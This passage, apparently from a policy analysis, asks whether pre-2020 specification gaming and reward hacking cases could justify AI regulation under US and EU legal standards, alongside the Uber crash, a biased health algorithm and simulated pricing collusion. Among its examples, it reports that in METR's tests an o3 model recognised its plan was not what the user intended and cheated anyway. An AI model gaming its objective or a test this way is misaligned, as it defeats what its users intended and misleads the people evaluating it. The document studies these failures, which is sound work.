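Recommendation systems therefore clearly pass the first two tests. By the end of 2019, the evidence of harm was partial, and the link between the harm and the proxy was plausible but unproven. An official could reasonably have cited these systems to justify demanding data from the companies, but could not have defended calling them proven cases.

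### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo running automated driving software that was still in development, with a human operator on board to supervise. Because the test took place on a public road, it affected someone who had never agreed to take part. Nobody disputes the harm, and anyone looking for a pre-2020 AI fatality will find this case quickly.

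In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against their becoming complacent, all of which the NTSB attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

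None of those causes is a badly chosen objective. The driving software presumably had objectives, but the NTSB didn't find that hitting someone had improved its score on any of them. Uber itself may have pursued test miles at the expense of safety, as an advocate of the comparison could argue, but that would be a failure by its managers, and managers at a haulage firm with no AI could fail in the same way.

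The crash still led investigators to ask for rules. In a letter to the head of the federal road-safety regulator, the NTSB listed the need for risk management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads as one of the safety issues. The case for such rules was already strong, with an identified victim and a full investigation behind it, and it didn't depend on a theory about reward functions. An official who added specification gaming to that case would only weaken it.

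### Do safety problems have to come from real cases?

Raji and Dobbe use the same crash to make a broader criticism of AI safety research. Their workshop paper went online in 2024, but its references suggest that they wrote it around 2020. They looked for real events that fit the categories in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

They matched three of the five problems:

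- *Safe exploration*: the Uber crash, and the death of a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 while the car's Autopilot was on.
- *Negative side effects*: a lawsuit against Netflix over the exposure of customers' private records through its contest to improve recommendations.
- *Scalable oversight*: a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years.

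The list includes neither reward hacking nor distributional shift. But Raji and Dobbe don't say that they searched for a real case of reward hacking and failed to find one, so their paper can't support the claim that none existed. They also don't cite the study of the health algorithm, although *Science* had published it by then.

One of their cases, Watson, is a failed proxy, though they don't call it that. Privacy laws kept Watson's developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and published studies. According to Raji and Dobbe, this made the advice too general and slow to adapt. When a new drug worked dramatically well for tumours with a particular mutation, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but the trial results included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's predictions. The failure cost money but didn't expose patients,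 because the hospital dropped the project before any doctor trusted Watson enough to use it on them.

Raji and Dobbe argue from these cases that researchers need to test their safety problems against real failures, or they will misjudge how engineers make decisions and how other people affect the outcome. In both car crashes, a safeguard existed and people failed to make it work. Uber's managers could check on operators after the fact but rarely did. The Tesla driver could have taken over at any moment, but had come to rely on the automation and did not understand its limits. The switch worked in both cases, so a laboratory study of whether an agent accepts being switched off would have found nothing wrong.

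(They overstate one detail. They call inadequate safety culture the official cause of the Uber crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and put safety culture behind the contributing factors. An official should quote the NTSB.)

The best reply to Raji and Dobbe is that real cases are scarce partly because companies control the evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that algorithms deployed on a large scale are typically proprietary, and that researchers without access to them have had to rely on theory or on algorithms they built themselves. If nobody outside a company can see what its product optimises, we can learn very little about how often proxy failures occur from how few have been confirmed. Insisting on real cases first would reward the most secretive companies and mean waiting for somebody to get hurt by a mechanism that researchers can already demonstrate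 quickly on a computer.

Krakovna and colleagues' point about designers' mistaken assumptions adds to this reply, though they were not answering Raji and Dobbe. On this view, the boat race is useful because an inspector can learn from it what to look for. Someone who had taken its lesson seriously in 2016 might have asked a health insurer whether cost was the same as need.

The reply succeeds as a defence of studying reward hacking before anyone has been hurt, and the Hugging Face breach a decade later made that defence look stronger. But it doesn't show that the catalogued cases are evidence of risk or effect. A regulator could not have learned from any number of simulated boats that doctors would leave the health algorithm's bias almost untouched, or that Uber's managers would neglect a check they already had. Raji and Dobbe are right about both points, and a regulator needs to know them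 when choosing between safeguards.

### What the catalogues left out

None of the 62 entries in the public copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* covers the health algorithm or recommendations on YouTube or Facebook. YouTube appears only as the place where people posted videos of their experiments. The copy dates from 2021 or later, so whoever maintained the list had more than a year to add the *Science* study.

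The main reason is probably that Krakovna requires entries to be hacks, and predicting cost accurately is not clearly one. A video-game boat circling a lagoon on fire is also a more striking submission than a table of insurance claims.

Catherine Olsson, one of the list's contributors, was also collecting real-world AI failures, and McGregor credits her among the people whose submissions helped build the AI Incident Database. The two kinds of case went into different collections even when the same person was gathering both, so the problem was not ignorance of real failures.

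Outside the catalogues, people described harmful proxies in the language of discrimination or product failure, so searching a database for "reward hacking" won't find these cases. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the cost proxy didn't work well, but its headline is about race, as is the study's title. Obermeyer and colleagues call the general problem "label choice bias", the label being whatever developers train an algorithm to predict. They think it is widespread. For instance, policing software predicts recorded crime, which partly depends on where the police were already looking, and hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

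A search for "AI failure" has the opposite problem of returning too much. Hoffmann uses that category for COMPAS, which US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as White ones. The category also covers an algorithm that cut the hours of home care for disabled people in Arkansas. The harm there was plain, but a better objective would not have prevented it, because a lawsuit traced it to errors in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which affected more than 19 percent of the people in the programme.

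The health algorithm harmed people through a bad proxy before 2020, so an official would be wrong to say that no AI product had done so. It would also be wrong to say that the gaming catalogues document such harm. Neither the catalogues nor the candidates considered here include a pre-2020 product whose software *found* a loophole in its objective and hurt somebody by using it. Nobody can cite such a product, though one may have existed, since very few outsiders had the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

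## Testing the cases against the legal standards for acting on a risk

Many regulators may act before anybody gets hurt, so the lack of a victim before 2020 doesn't determine whether a catalogued case can support a rule. What a regulator has to show depends on the law or guidance it works under, as four standards illustrate. They bind the US workplace-safety agency, the US consumer-protection agency, US federal agencies that follow White House guidance, and the European Commission.

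### Significant risk and the benzene decision

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted workplace exposure to the industrial chemical benzene from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but only one study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to a risk at 10 parts per million. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, but all three had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA relied mainly on a general policy for carcinogens. Unless industry could prove that some level was safe, OSHA assumed that none was and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

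The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, read the workplace-safety statute as requiring two findings before OSHA sets any permanent standard:

- the workplace poses a significant risk of material harm to health
- a change in practices would remove or reduce that risk

"Safe" does not mean free of risk, Stevens argued, since few people would call driving a car unsafe.

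The opinion also explains how an agency can prove a significant risk. OSHA had to show with substantial evidence that the risk was more likely than not to be significant. It didn't need an exact probability, and it didn't have to wait for deaths. It could make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. Stevens offered two examples: odds of one in a billion of dying from a drink of chlorinated water are clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant for regularly breathing petrol vapour. (Only three of the nine justices joined this part, so an official should cite it as a plurality's view.)

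The risk from benzene may have been close to the risk in the second example. An industry witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to one death per 2,000 workers. Stevens objected that OSHA had rejected this estimate without itself finding that the risk was significant, but he didn't rule that the estimated risk was too low to be significant.

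The decision is a problem for anyone relying on laboratory cases. Under OSHA's policy, expert testimony that a substance had caused cancer in animals would have been enough to justify strict limits on any exposure. Stevens rejected that reading of the statute because thousands of workplace substances would qualify. An animal test resembles workplace exposure more closely than the boat race resembles real-world use of AI, because the animal breathes the same chemical as the workers.

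The boat race supports neither finding. Feldt's aircraft arrestor comes closer, because a badly braked landing could injure a pilot at work, but nobody installed the controller. The catalogue as a whole can't show that a risk is significant, because it doesn't give the total number of systems tested. It contains some evidence relevant to the second finding, such as the fixes that eventually worked for Sims and Ofria, but a regulator would still need to know whether similar fixes work in a factory.

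A later decision shows how demanding the test can be. A US Department of Justice brief describes how the Secretary of Labor dealt with dust in cottonseed oil mills in 1985. All the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity similar to that found in cotton textile mills, and all recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. Evidence of a mechanism in a real workplace, supported by findings from a comparable industry, was therefore not enough for a stricter limit.

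### Likely injury and the FTC's unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to stop unfair practices. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, a guide to the statute, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits don't outweigh the injury

This test looks easier to meet than OSHA's because a likely injury is enough. It also doesn't require intent, so nobody has to prove that a developer wanted its system to misbehave. The U.S. Code (2018) also covers some practices in foreign commerce if they are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, so a developer abroad isn't automatically exempt.

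But the test concerns what a business does to consumers. No consumer was involved when OpenAI trained the boat agent, or in the experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected. Elite Dangerous, the one public product on the master list, did have paying customers, but it would be hard to call the loss of a virtual spaceship a substantial injury.

A catalogued case could still help once the FTC is examining a specific product. Suppose a company sells a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up, and some owners report that it tips rubbish onto the stairs at night. An FTC lawyer who wants to show that more owners are likely to fall could cite earlier systems that learned similar ways to raise their scores. Those cases would also make it hard for the company to claim that nobody knew this could happen. The lawyer would still need evidence about this robot, including how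 often it tips out its bin and whether owners could prevent it by changing a setting.

The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied comes much closer to meeting the test. Patients could hardly avoid a score that their health system had bought and applied. A better proxy was available, so the benefits of the one used would be a weak defence. The FTC would have to argue that patients are the relevant consumers of software sold to hospitals, and that missing out on extra care is a substantial injury.

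The FTC can also make general rules about unfair practices, but section 18 of the FTC Act first requires it to have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. A list of striking cases can't provide evidence of prevalence, for the same reason that it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### The White House guidance on regulating AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews major federal regulations for the White House. In January 2020 it published draft guidance on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector, and it issued the final version on 17 November. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, the final version, expects an agency to:

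- identify a specific problem, and consider whether existing rules or voluntary measures could deal with it
- compare the risk from the AI application with the risk people would face without it
- estimate the benefits and costs of the alternatives, in numbers where possible

The guidance's wording on precaution is stronger than its legal effect. Agencies "must avoid" a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard", and should, where appropriate, avoid "hazard-based and unnecessarily precautionary approaches". An official could fairly argue that a modest testing requirement fits neither description. The guidance applies only as far as the law permits, so it can't override a statute that requires an agency to act on less evidence.

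On 9 January 2020, days after the draft appeared, Peter Feldman, a commissioner at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, wrote to the commission's acting chairman about the draft. Feldman (2020) repeated the warning against impossibly high standards from its passage on precaution.

The final version is harder to satisfy with anecdotes than the draft. It favours "evidence-based" rules that address "specific and identifiable risks", a phrase that does not appear in the January draft, also by Vought (2020). It also adds a presumption that regulations should permit an AI application if it reduces the risk that would otherwise exist. If a badly specified braking controller would injure two people per million landings and the system it replaces injures five, the agency would be expected to allow the controller, even if everyone agreed that it was gaming its score.

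None of the catalogued cases includes such a comparison. The boat race post compares the agent with human players, but only on points. The cases also don't help estimate benefits. Vought suggests counting units such as accidents avoided, but the master list describes no injuries that a rule could have prevented.

Both versions of the guidance warn that an AI application pursuing its defined goals may depart from what people originally intended, with unintended consequences for safety, privacy and civil rights, though neither cites an example. The White House has already accepted that objectives can go wrong, so an official working under this guidance doesn't need the boat race to prove it. The official does need a product, a comparison and an estimate, none of which are in the catalogue.

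The cases could be more useful for the voluntary measures in the guidance, which include industry standards and pilot programmes that collect data for future rules. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* expresses concern about the guidance's long-term effect on AI regulation but approves of its sector-by-sector approach. That approach suits a rule for aircraft brakes or hospital software better than a general rule for reward functions, which an official might be tempted to propose because the catalogue is so varied.

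### The European Commission's approach to precaution

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when the Commission will act on a risk that scientists can't yet measure. It was written with environmental and health risks in mind, long before AI was a subject of regulation. It is general guidance and doesn't change EU law. There are two conditions for using the principle:

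- somebody has identified potentially harmful effects of a phenomenon, product or process
- a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty

There must also be reasonable grounds for concern that the effects would be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen.

This is the most receptive of the four standards. Under it, decision-makers should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect, or of any estimate of probability, to justify doing nothing. They should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible, as Amodei and colleagues surely would have been in 2016. The Commission also accepts evidence from models, listing animal tests among the ways risk assessors allow for uncertainty.

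The boat race still fails the first condition because it suggests no danger to health or the environment. The aircraft arrestor could meet it if someone proposed developing real braking software the same way. One could also argue that the whole catalogue identifies a harmful *process*, namely training a system on a loose proxy. This argument is weaker because the process is mostly harmless and so common that the concern would apply to almost any AI product.

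The second condition is the larger obstacle. Before a decision to act, the Commission wants an attempt at all four steps of risk assessment, including an estimate of who is exposed. The danger from specification gaming may have been uncertain in 2019, but that uncertainty would be a reason for precaution only if it remained after such an attempt. A list of anecdotes that nobody has followed up is only a reason to start the assessment.

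Starting a research programme may itself count as a response. The Commission's examples of precautionary action range from binding law to funding research or warning the public, and regulators may also decide to do nothing. Binding measures must be proportionate to the desired level of protection, consistent with measures already taken in similar fields, based on an examination of benefits and costs, and open to revision as the science develops. On these terms, the catalogue could justify a research programme, but it would need much more support to justify a ban.

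The principle can also change who has to produce the evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official EU summary, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except with products such as medicines and pesticides. Under a precautionary measure, the producer may have to prove that there is no danger, but the authorities have to decide this case by case.

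### The cases against each element

The table gives the results for the boat race, the evolution anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, and the master list as a whole.

| Body and element | Boat race | Evolution anecdotes | Whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA: significant risk to workers' health | No | No | No: it has no denominator |
| OSHA: a change in practices would reduce the risk | No: nobody reported testing a remedy | Only within the experiments | Only within the experiments |
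| FTC: substantial injury to consumers, actual or likely | No | No | No |
| FTC: injury unavoidable and not outweighed by benefits | No injury to assess | No injury to assess | No injury to assess |
| OMB: specific and identifiable problem | No | Possibly, if an official names a similar product | Possibly, if an official names a similar product |
| OMB: comparison with the risk without AI | No | No | No |
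| OMB: estimate of benefits and costs | No | No | No |
| European Commission: potentially harmful effect identified | No | Possibly, for the aircraft arrestor | Possibly, as a process |
| European Commission: evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | No | No | No, but it could justify starting one |

The boat race meets none of the standards in the table, although people cite it more readily than any other case. An official who has to choose one pre-2020 case for a legal argument would do better with the arrestor, because its failure would at least matter in the real version of the task.

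### Legislatures can act on less

None of these standards limits a legislature in the same way. Chief Justice Burger wrote in the benzene case that Congress is "the ultimate regulator" and that the courts' job is to interpret its statutes. OSHA lost because it had claimed a power that, on the Court's reading, Congress had not granted. Congress could have granted more, and Stevens pointed out that for some toxic substances it had required the party opposing a rule to prove that the substance was safe.

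EU law already requires approval before sale for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which the European Commission describes as one way of applying the precautionary principle. A legislature could do the same for AI. Without first finding a significant risk, it could require developers to show that they have searched their scoring systems for loopholes before selling a product for use in hospitals. Specification gaming cases are reasonable evidence in a debate over such a rule, because they show why a good score doesn't prove that a product is good.

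This freedom has limits. Stevens warned that a statute allowing OSHA to regulate without finding any significant risk might be unconstitutional, because it would give the agency too much of Congress's power. A legislature that acts on little evidence therefore still has to tell the regulator what to look for. How much evidence the legislature should demand is a separate question.

### Pricing algorithms in simulated markets

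At least one other kind of simulated misbehaviour did get serious attention from regulators before 2020. Economists had begun to ask whether pricing software could learn to keep prices high without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* and circulated earlier as a working paper under the same title. They state in the working paper's abstract that they ran the simulations to inform the debate on competition policy.

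In the basic version, two simulated firms sell similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm uses a reinforcement learning method called *Q-learning*. Its algorithm can choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. It stores both firms' prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price it could charge, it keeps an estimate of long-run profit, making 3,375 estimates in all.

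After each round, the algorithm updates one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest round gets, and δ determines how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 10. If the algorithm earns 0.3 this round and its best estimate for the next situation is also 10, the new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 10), or 9.97. Learning is slow because each round changes only one estimate, usually by a small amount. The algorithms choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

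The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and tried a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation rate. They measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If competitive profit were 100 and monopoly profit 200, a firm earning 185 would have a profit gain of 0.85. Across the grid, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent.

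High prices alone don't prove collusion, because algorithms that had failed to learn might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for punishment of price cuts. When one algorithm cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices for a limited time, and then both gradually raised their prices again. In the setting they studied most closely, both algorithms were playing their best response to each other in about half the sessions, and on average the algorithms gave up only 0.2 percent of the available payoff.

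They also ran controls in which collusion shouldn't be profitable. When they made the algorithms short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from rounding to the available prices. The gain rose slightly again at even lower values of δ, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Algorithms with no memory, which can't punish rivals, also priced close to the competitive level. Adding a third or fourth firm reduced collusion, but it remained substantial.

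The main weakness is how long the algorithms took to settle, which averaged 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the grid. That would be about 97 years if they changed prices every hour, or a year and seven months if they changed them every minute. The researchers note that prices begin to rise much earlier, but they treat the time scale as an open issue.

### What the competition authorities did with the experiments

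The French and German competition authorities, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt, discussed experiments of this kind in their joint study of November 2019, *Algorithms and Competition*. They distinguished algorithms that help people carry out an existing agreement, algorithms that competitors obtain from the same outside supplier, and separate algorithms that learn to coordinate by themselves. The experiments concern only the last type. The authorities took the results seriously but left open whether they would hold in real markets, because the experiments used simplified conditions. They concluded that existing competition law was sufficient for the situations they had seen.

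So even a controlled experiment with a clear measure of collusion didn't persuade these authorities that they needed a new rule, though it helped put the possibility on their agenda.

Field evidence followed in 2020 with *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in revised form in 2024. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In the 2020 version, profit margins rose by about 9 percent at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software but rose by about 28 percent when both did.

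This is the pattern we would expect if the algorithms had learned to coordinate. It isn't proof, because the researchers never saw the software and had to infer who was using it. But it provided evidence from real stations and customers for a result previously seen only in computer simulations.

### Why this evidence was easier to use

The pricing experiments had a proper experimental design, but they did not fully have any of the other three features that might explain the difference, which are an existing legal wrong, an identified market and a measurable loss.

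*Legal wrong.* Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal, but the simulated firms made no agreement and didn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues say that this form of collusion would defy current antitrust policy, which typically targets explicit agreements. The experiment therefore exposed a possible gap in the law. One advantage was that competition authorities already accepted overcharging through coordination as a harm and had the job of preventing it.

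*Market.* The simulated market represented no particular industry, although economists have applied its demand model to many. For real markets, Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. They also mention petrol stations. A regulator therefore knew which markets to examine, information the gaming catalogues don't provide.

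*Loss.* The profit gain measures the firms' benefit rather than customers' losses. But the competitive price is known in the simulation, so anyone can calculate how far the actual price exceeds it. The boat example has no equivalent baseline, and the boat's extra points harmed nobody.

The contrast with the catalogues is greatest in experimental design. The researchers chose the settings in advance, ran each one 1,000 times, reported the average, and showed that collusion largely disappeared when it wasn't profitable. The boat race post describes no comparable experiment.

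The experiment also drew attention partly because competition officials were already examining algorithmic collusion, not only because its evidence was good. The FTC held a hearing that covered the subject in November 2018, and the Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on it the same year, well before the experiment appeared in a journal.

### Where the comparison fails

The pricing algorithms were probably not gaming their specification, because the firms wanted profit and the algorithms produced it. Customers lost, but their interests were never part of the objective. A developer whose robot tips out its bin has a reason to fix the robot, but a firm whose software has learned to collude has a reason to leave it alone. A rule requiring developers to check that their systems do what was intended would therefore not prevent collusion.

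The simulations also differ in purpose. Calvano and colleagues built theirs to model a market, using a theory that competition authorities already accepted, so officials could argue about whether the model was realistic. CoastRunners doesn't model anything, so critics can't test the evidence by asking whether the game's lagoon is realistic, and nobody can improve the evidence by making the lagoon more realistic.

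Specification gaming is easier to investigate than the petrol case in one respect. An inspector can check in a test room whether a cleaning robot tips out its bin, but can't rerun the German petrol market without the software. The petrol study was possible only because German law requires stations to report price changes to a public body, so records existed for stations with and without signs of the software. A comparable study of specification gaming would need records of what products optimise and what happens to their users, which few outsiders have.

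## What policy documents from 2016 to 2020 did with the examples

The White House heard about specification gaming in 2016, three years before the French and German authorities published their study of pricing algorithms. That June, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, asked the public for information about AI. It received 161 responses, and it also co-hosted five public workshops that year with universities and other groups.

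Respondents could not have cited the boat race, because OpenAI didn't publish it until December. Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes and Krakovna's list came out in 2018. Older cases such as Sims's falling creatures were in print, but nobody had yet gathered them into a list that a busy official might read. Respondents could have cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had appeared that June, but its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot.

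### The 2016 consultation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to the consultation and later published excerpts from other people's responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The excerpts come only from responses about safety and long-term outcomes, so they aren't representative of all 161 responses.

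Nick Bostrom responded for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He proposed four research topics that he considered ready to start, including reward hacking. He wanted to know how to stop algorithms from reaching "destructive solutions by taking their objective very literally", for example by causing problems in order to earn a reward for solving them. A robot that tips out its bin so that it can pick up the dirt again does this. Because Bostrom was proposing research, he needed only evidence of mechanism. But presenting the four topics as ways to address "long term concerns" turned out to be a handicap.

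Alex Kozak of X, formerly Google X, described the same problem very differently. He endorsed the whole list in *Concrete Problems* as the right set of challenges for people building "better and safer real-world products". His example of reward hacking was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess. Google researchers had co-written the paper, so his support wasn't independent, but it shows a company could present reward hacking to the government as an ordinary product-safety problem.

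An opponent of regulation would probably prefer to quote Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, who urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms "in the absence of any quantifiable risk along these lines". "These lines" refers to a runaway malevolent AI, and the passage doesn't mention reward functions or cleaning robots, so it would be unfair to quote him as rejecting evidence of reward hacking. His standard would still exclude the catalogued cases, because they lack the denominator needed to quantify a risk.

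Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. A specification gaming case answers this well. Sims's creatures had no will or consciousness and stayed within the parameters he had set, but they still fell over when he wanted them to walk. One good case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, so this answer doesn't depend on how often such cases occur.

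Two other responses came closer to recommending action. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the habit, common in computer security, of trying to break their own systems. He pointed out that lawmakers already understand the problem because they have long seen people find loopholes. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a research society, suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. His example was the race for speed in financial trading, a market that already has a regulator.

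### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) followed on 12 October. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and this White House report gave reward hacking considerable space. It reprinted the overview of all five problems from *Concrete Problems*, including the robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up, four months after the paper appeared in June. Several workshop speakers had mentioned the paper, and its first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the workshop on safety.

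Oddly, though, the council concluded from it that the examples show how an AI system's intelligence can be "deep but narrow", and it summed up the problem as how to give machines common sense. This fits the robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical socket, but not the one that hides the mess, which may understand that the mess is still there. Common sense might only help that robot hide the mess better. METR's later tests of o3 support this reading, since the model wrote that its plan wasn't what the user intended and cheated anyway. The council's version also implies that the problem should fade as systems become more intelligent, whereas Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common.

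The report's recommendations on fairness were stronger than its recommendations on safety. In discussing fairness, the council cited ProPublica's investigation of the risk scores that some judges used, and a separate report that questioned predictive policing tools. It then recommended that federal agencies take extra care to verify any AI system they use for important decisions about individuals. It also told agencies that give grants to state and local governments to review the terms, so that AI products bought with the money would come with evidence that they work and are fair. A state that wants the money has to meet the grant conditions, even though they aren't quite regulations.

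The council's main safety example was the imaginary robot. In its safety recommendation, the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies, but no agency, to keep working towards a mature field of safety engineering.

Documented harm is probably part of the reason the fairness cases led to stronger recommendations. Those cases also involved courts, prisons and police, which are public bodies that the White House could influence through its own agencies and grants. By contrast, no federal programme in 2016 was buying cleaning robots that might hide messes instead of removing them.

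The council was willing to use invented examples. It borrowed one from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how bias can arise unintentionally. In his example, an online service trains a model to spot false names. The model learns that a unique first name is more likely to be false, which is true across the whole population. But members of a small ethnic group with its own distinctive names also tend to have rare first names, so the model wrongly flags them. Like the cleaning robot, the example is hypothetical and explains a mechanism.

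The council's conclusion that long-term worries about super-intelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy" is easy to misuse, because it concerned machines far more capable than any that existed. The council discussed reward hacking elsewhere in the report, as a practical problem in making a household robot safe. It also argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and to fund research on the rest. By that reasoning, an example of reward hacking in an existing product would have belonged in current policy. But anyone who presented reward hacking as a long-term concern, as Bostrom had, was placing it among the risks that the council had decided to leave mostly to researchers.

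The council's regulatory approach also left little room for a general rule about objectives. The council wanted policymakers to start with the regulations that already covered a product, ask whether those addressed the risk, and weigh the risks that AI adds against the ones it removes. Its model was the Department of Transportation, which was building its own expertise and test sites and planned to permit more uses as evidence of safe operation accumulated.

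The most useful statement for a regulator, in the section on safety, is that practitioners shouldn't deploy a system unless they can reach justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, though the council proposed no way to enforce it.

### What OpenAI told Congress

Witnesses from OpenAI gave written testimony to House committees at least four times between April 2018 and June 2019. OpenAI had published the boat race example, so its witnesses were in a good position to cite it.

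The first witness was Jack Clark, who had co-written the boat race post and was then OpenAI's strategy and communications director. He testified on 18 April 2018, sixteen days after Krakovna posted her list. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) mentions neither the boat nor reward hacking. Clark came closest when he told the subcommittee that AI systems make mistakes that "seem alien" to their developers and could cause accidents, but he gave no example of such a mistake.

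His concrete examples were about misuse and bias. He described deepfakes, which put one person's face on another's body in a video, and a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had contributed to. A cleaning robot appears in this testimony too, but here somebody has converted it to deliver a bomb. He asked for shared ethical norms, more money for doctoral students and retraining, and better government measurement of AI progress. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, he told the members that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient".

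Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified before two House science subcommittees on 26 June 2018. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he divided the problems of AI into two groups. The first involved existing, narrow systems and included fairness, transparency, privacy and bias. He thought these problems were the easiest to understand and act on because the systems already existed. The second group concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. For AGI, he asked how to avoid systems that cause harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal", and compared such harm to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008.

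That phrase is a fair description of specification gaming. But Brockman placed it among the problems of machines that did not yet exist, although his company had published an example from one of its own machines eighteen months earlier. His two recommendations were to measure progress in AI and to lay the foundations for international coordination.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the official record from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, includes the discussion that followed. Members asked about jobs, education, China, diversity, crime, the electricity grid and weapons in space, but nobody mentioned the boat. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, came close to the subject near the end, when he said he had learned from OpenAI that these systems often produce surprising results and that researchers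 therefore needed safe environments to test them in. The congressman who had asked the question called the answers very informative and yielded back his time.

Representative Neal Dunn did ask in writing about a different laboratory demonstration, a system from the MIT Media Lab called Norman. He wanted to know how anyone could prevent AI "psychopaths" like it. Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that Norman was a publicity stunt. As far as he could tell, its makers had deliberately fed it false and misleading data, which produced a confused system. So a vivid example with a memorable name could reach Congress without having harmed anyone, but the first expert to answer dismissed this one. The boat race would have been harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had tried to train a good racer and had reported what happened.

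### The boat race reaches Congress

The boat race reached Congress a year later. Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, testified twice in June 2019. He spoke to the House Intelligence Committee about fake media on 13 June and to the House Science Committee about the social and ethical implications of AI on 26 June. The written version of the second testimony, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019), includes a section on how learning algorithms fail.

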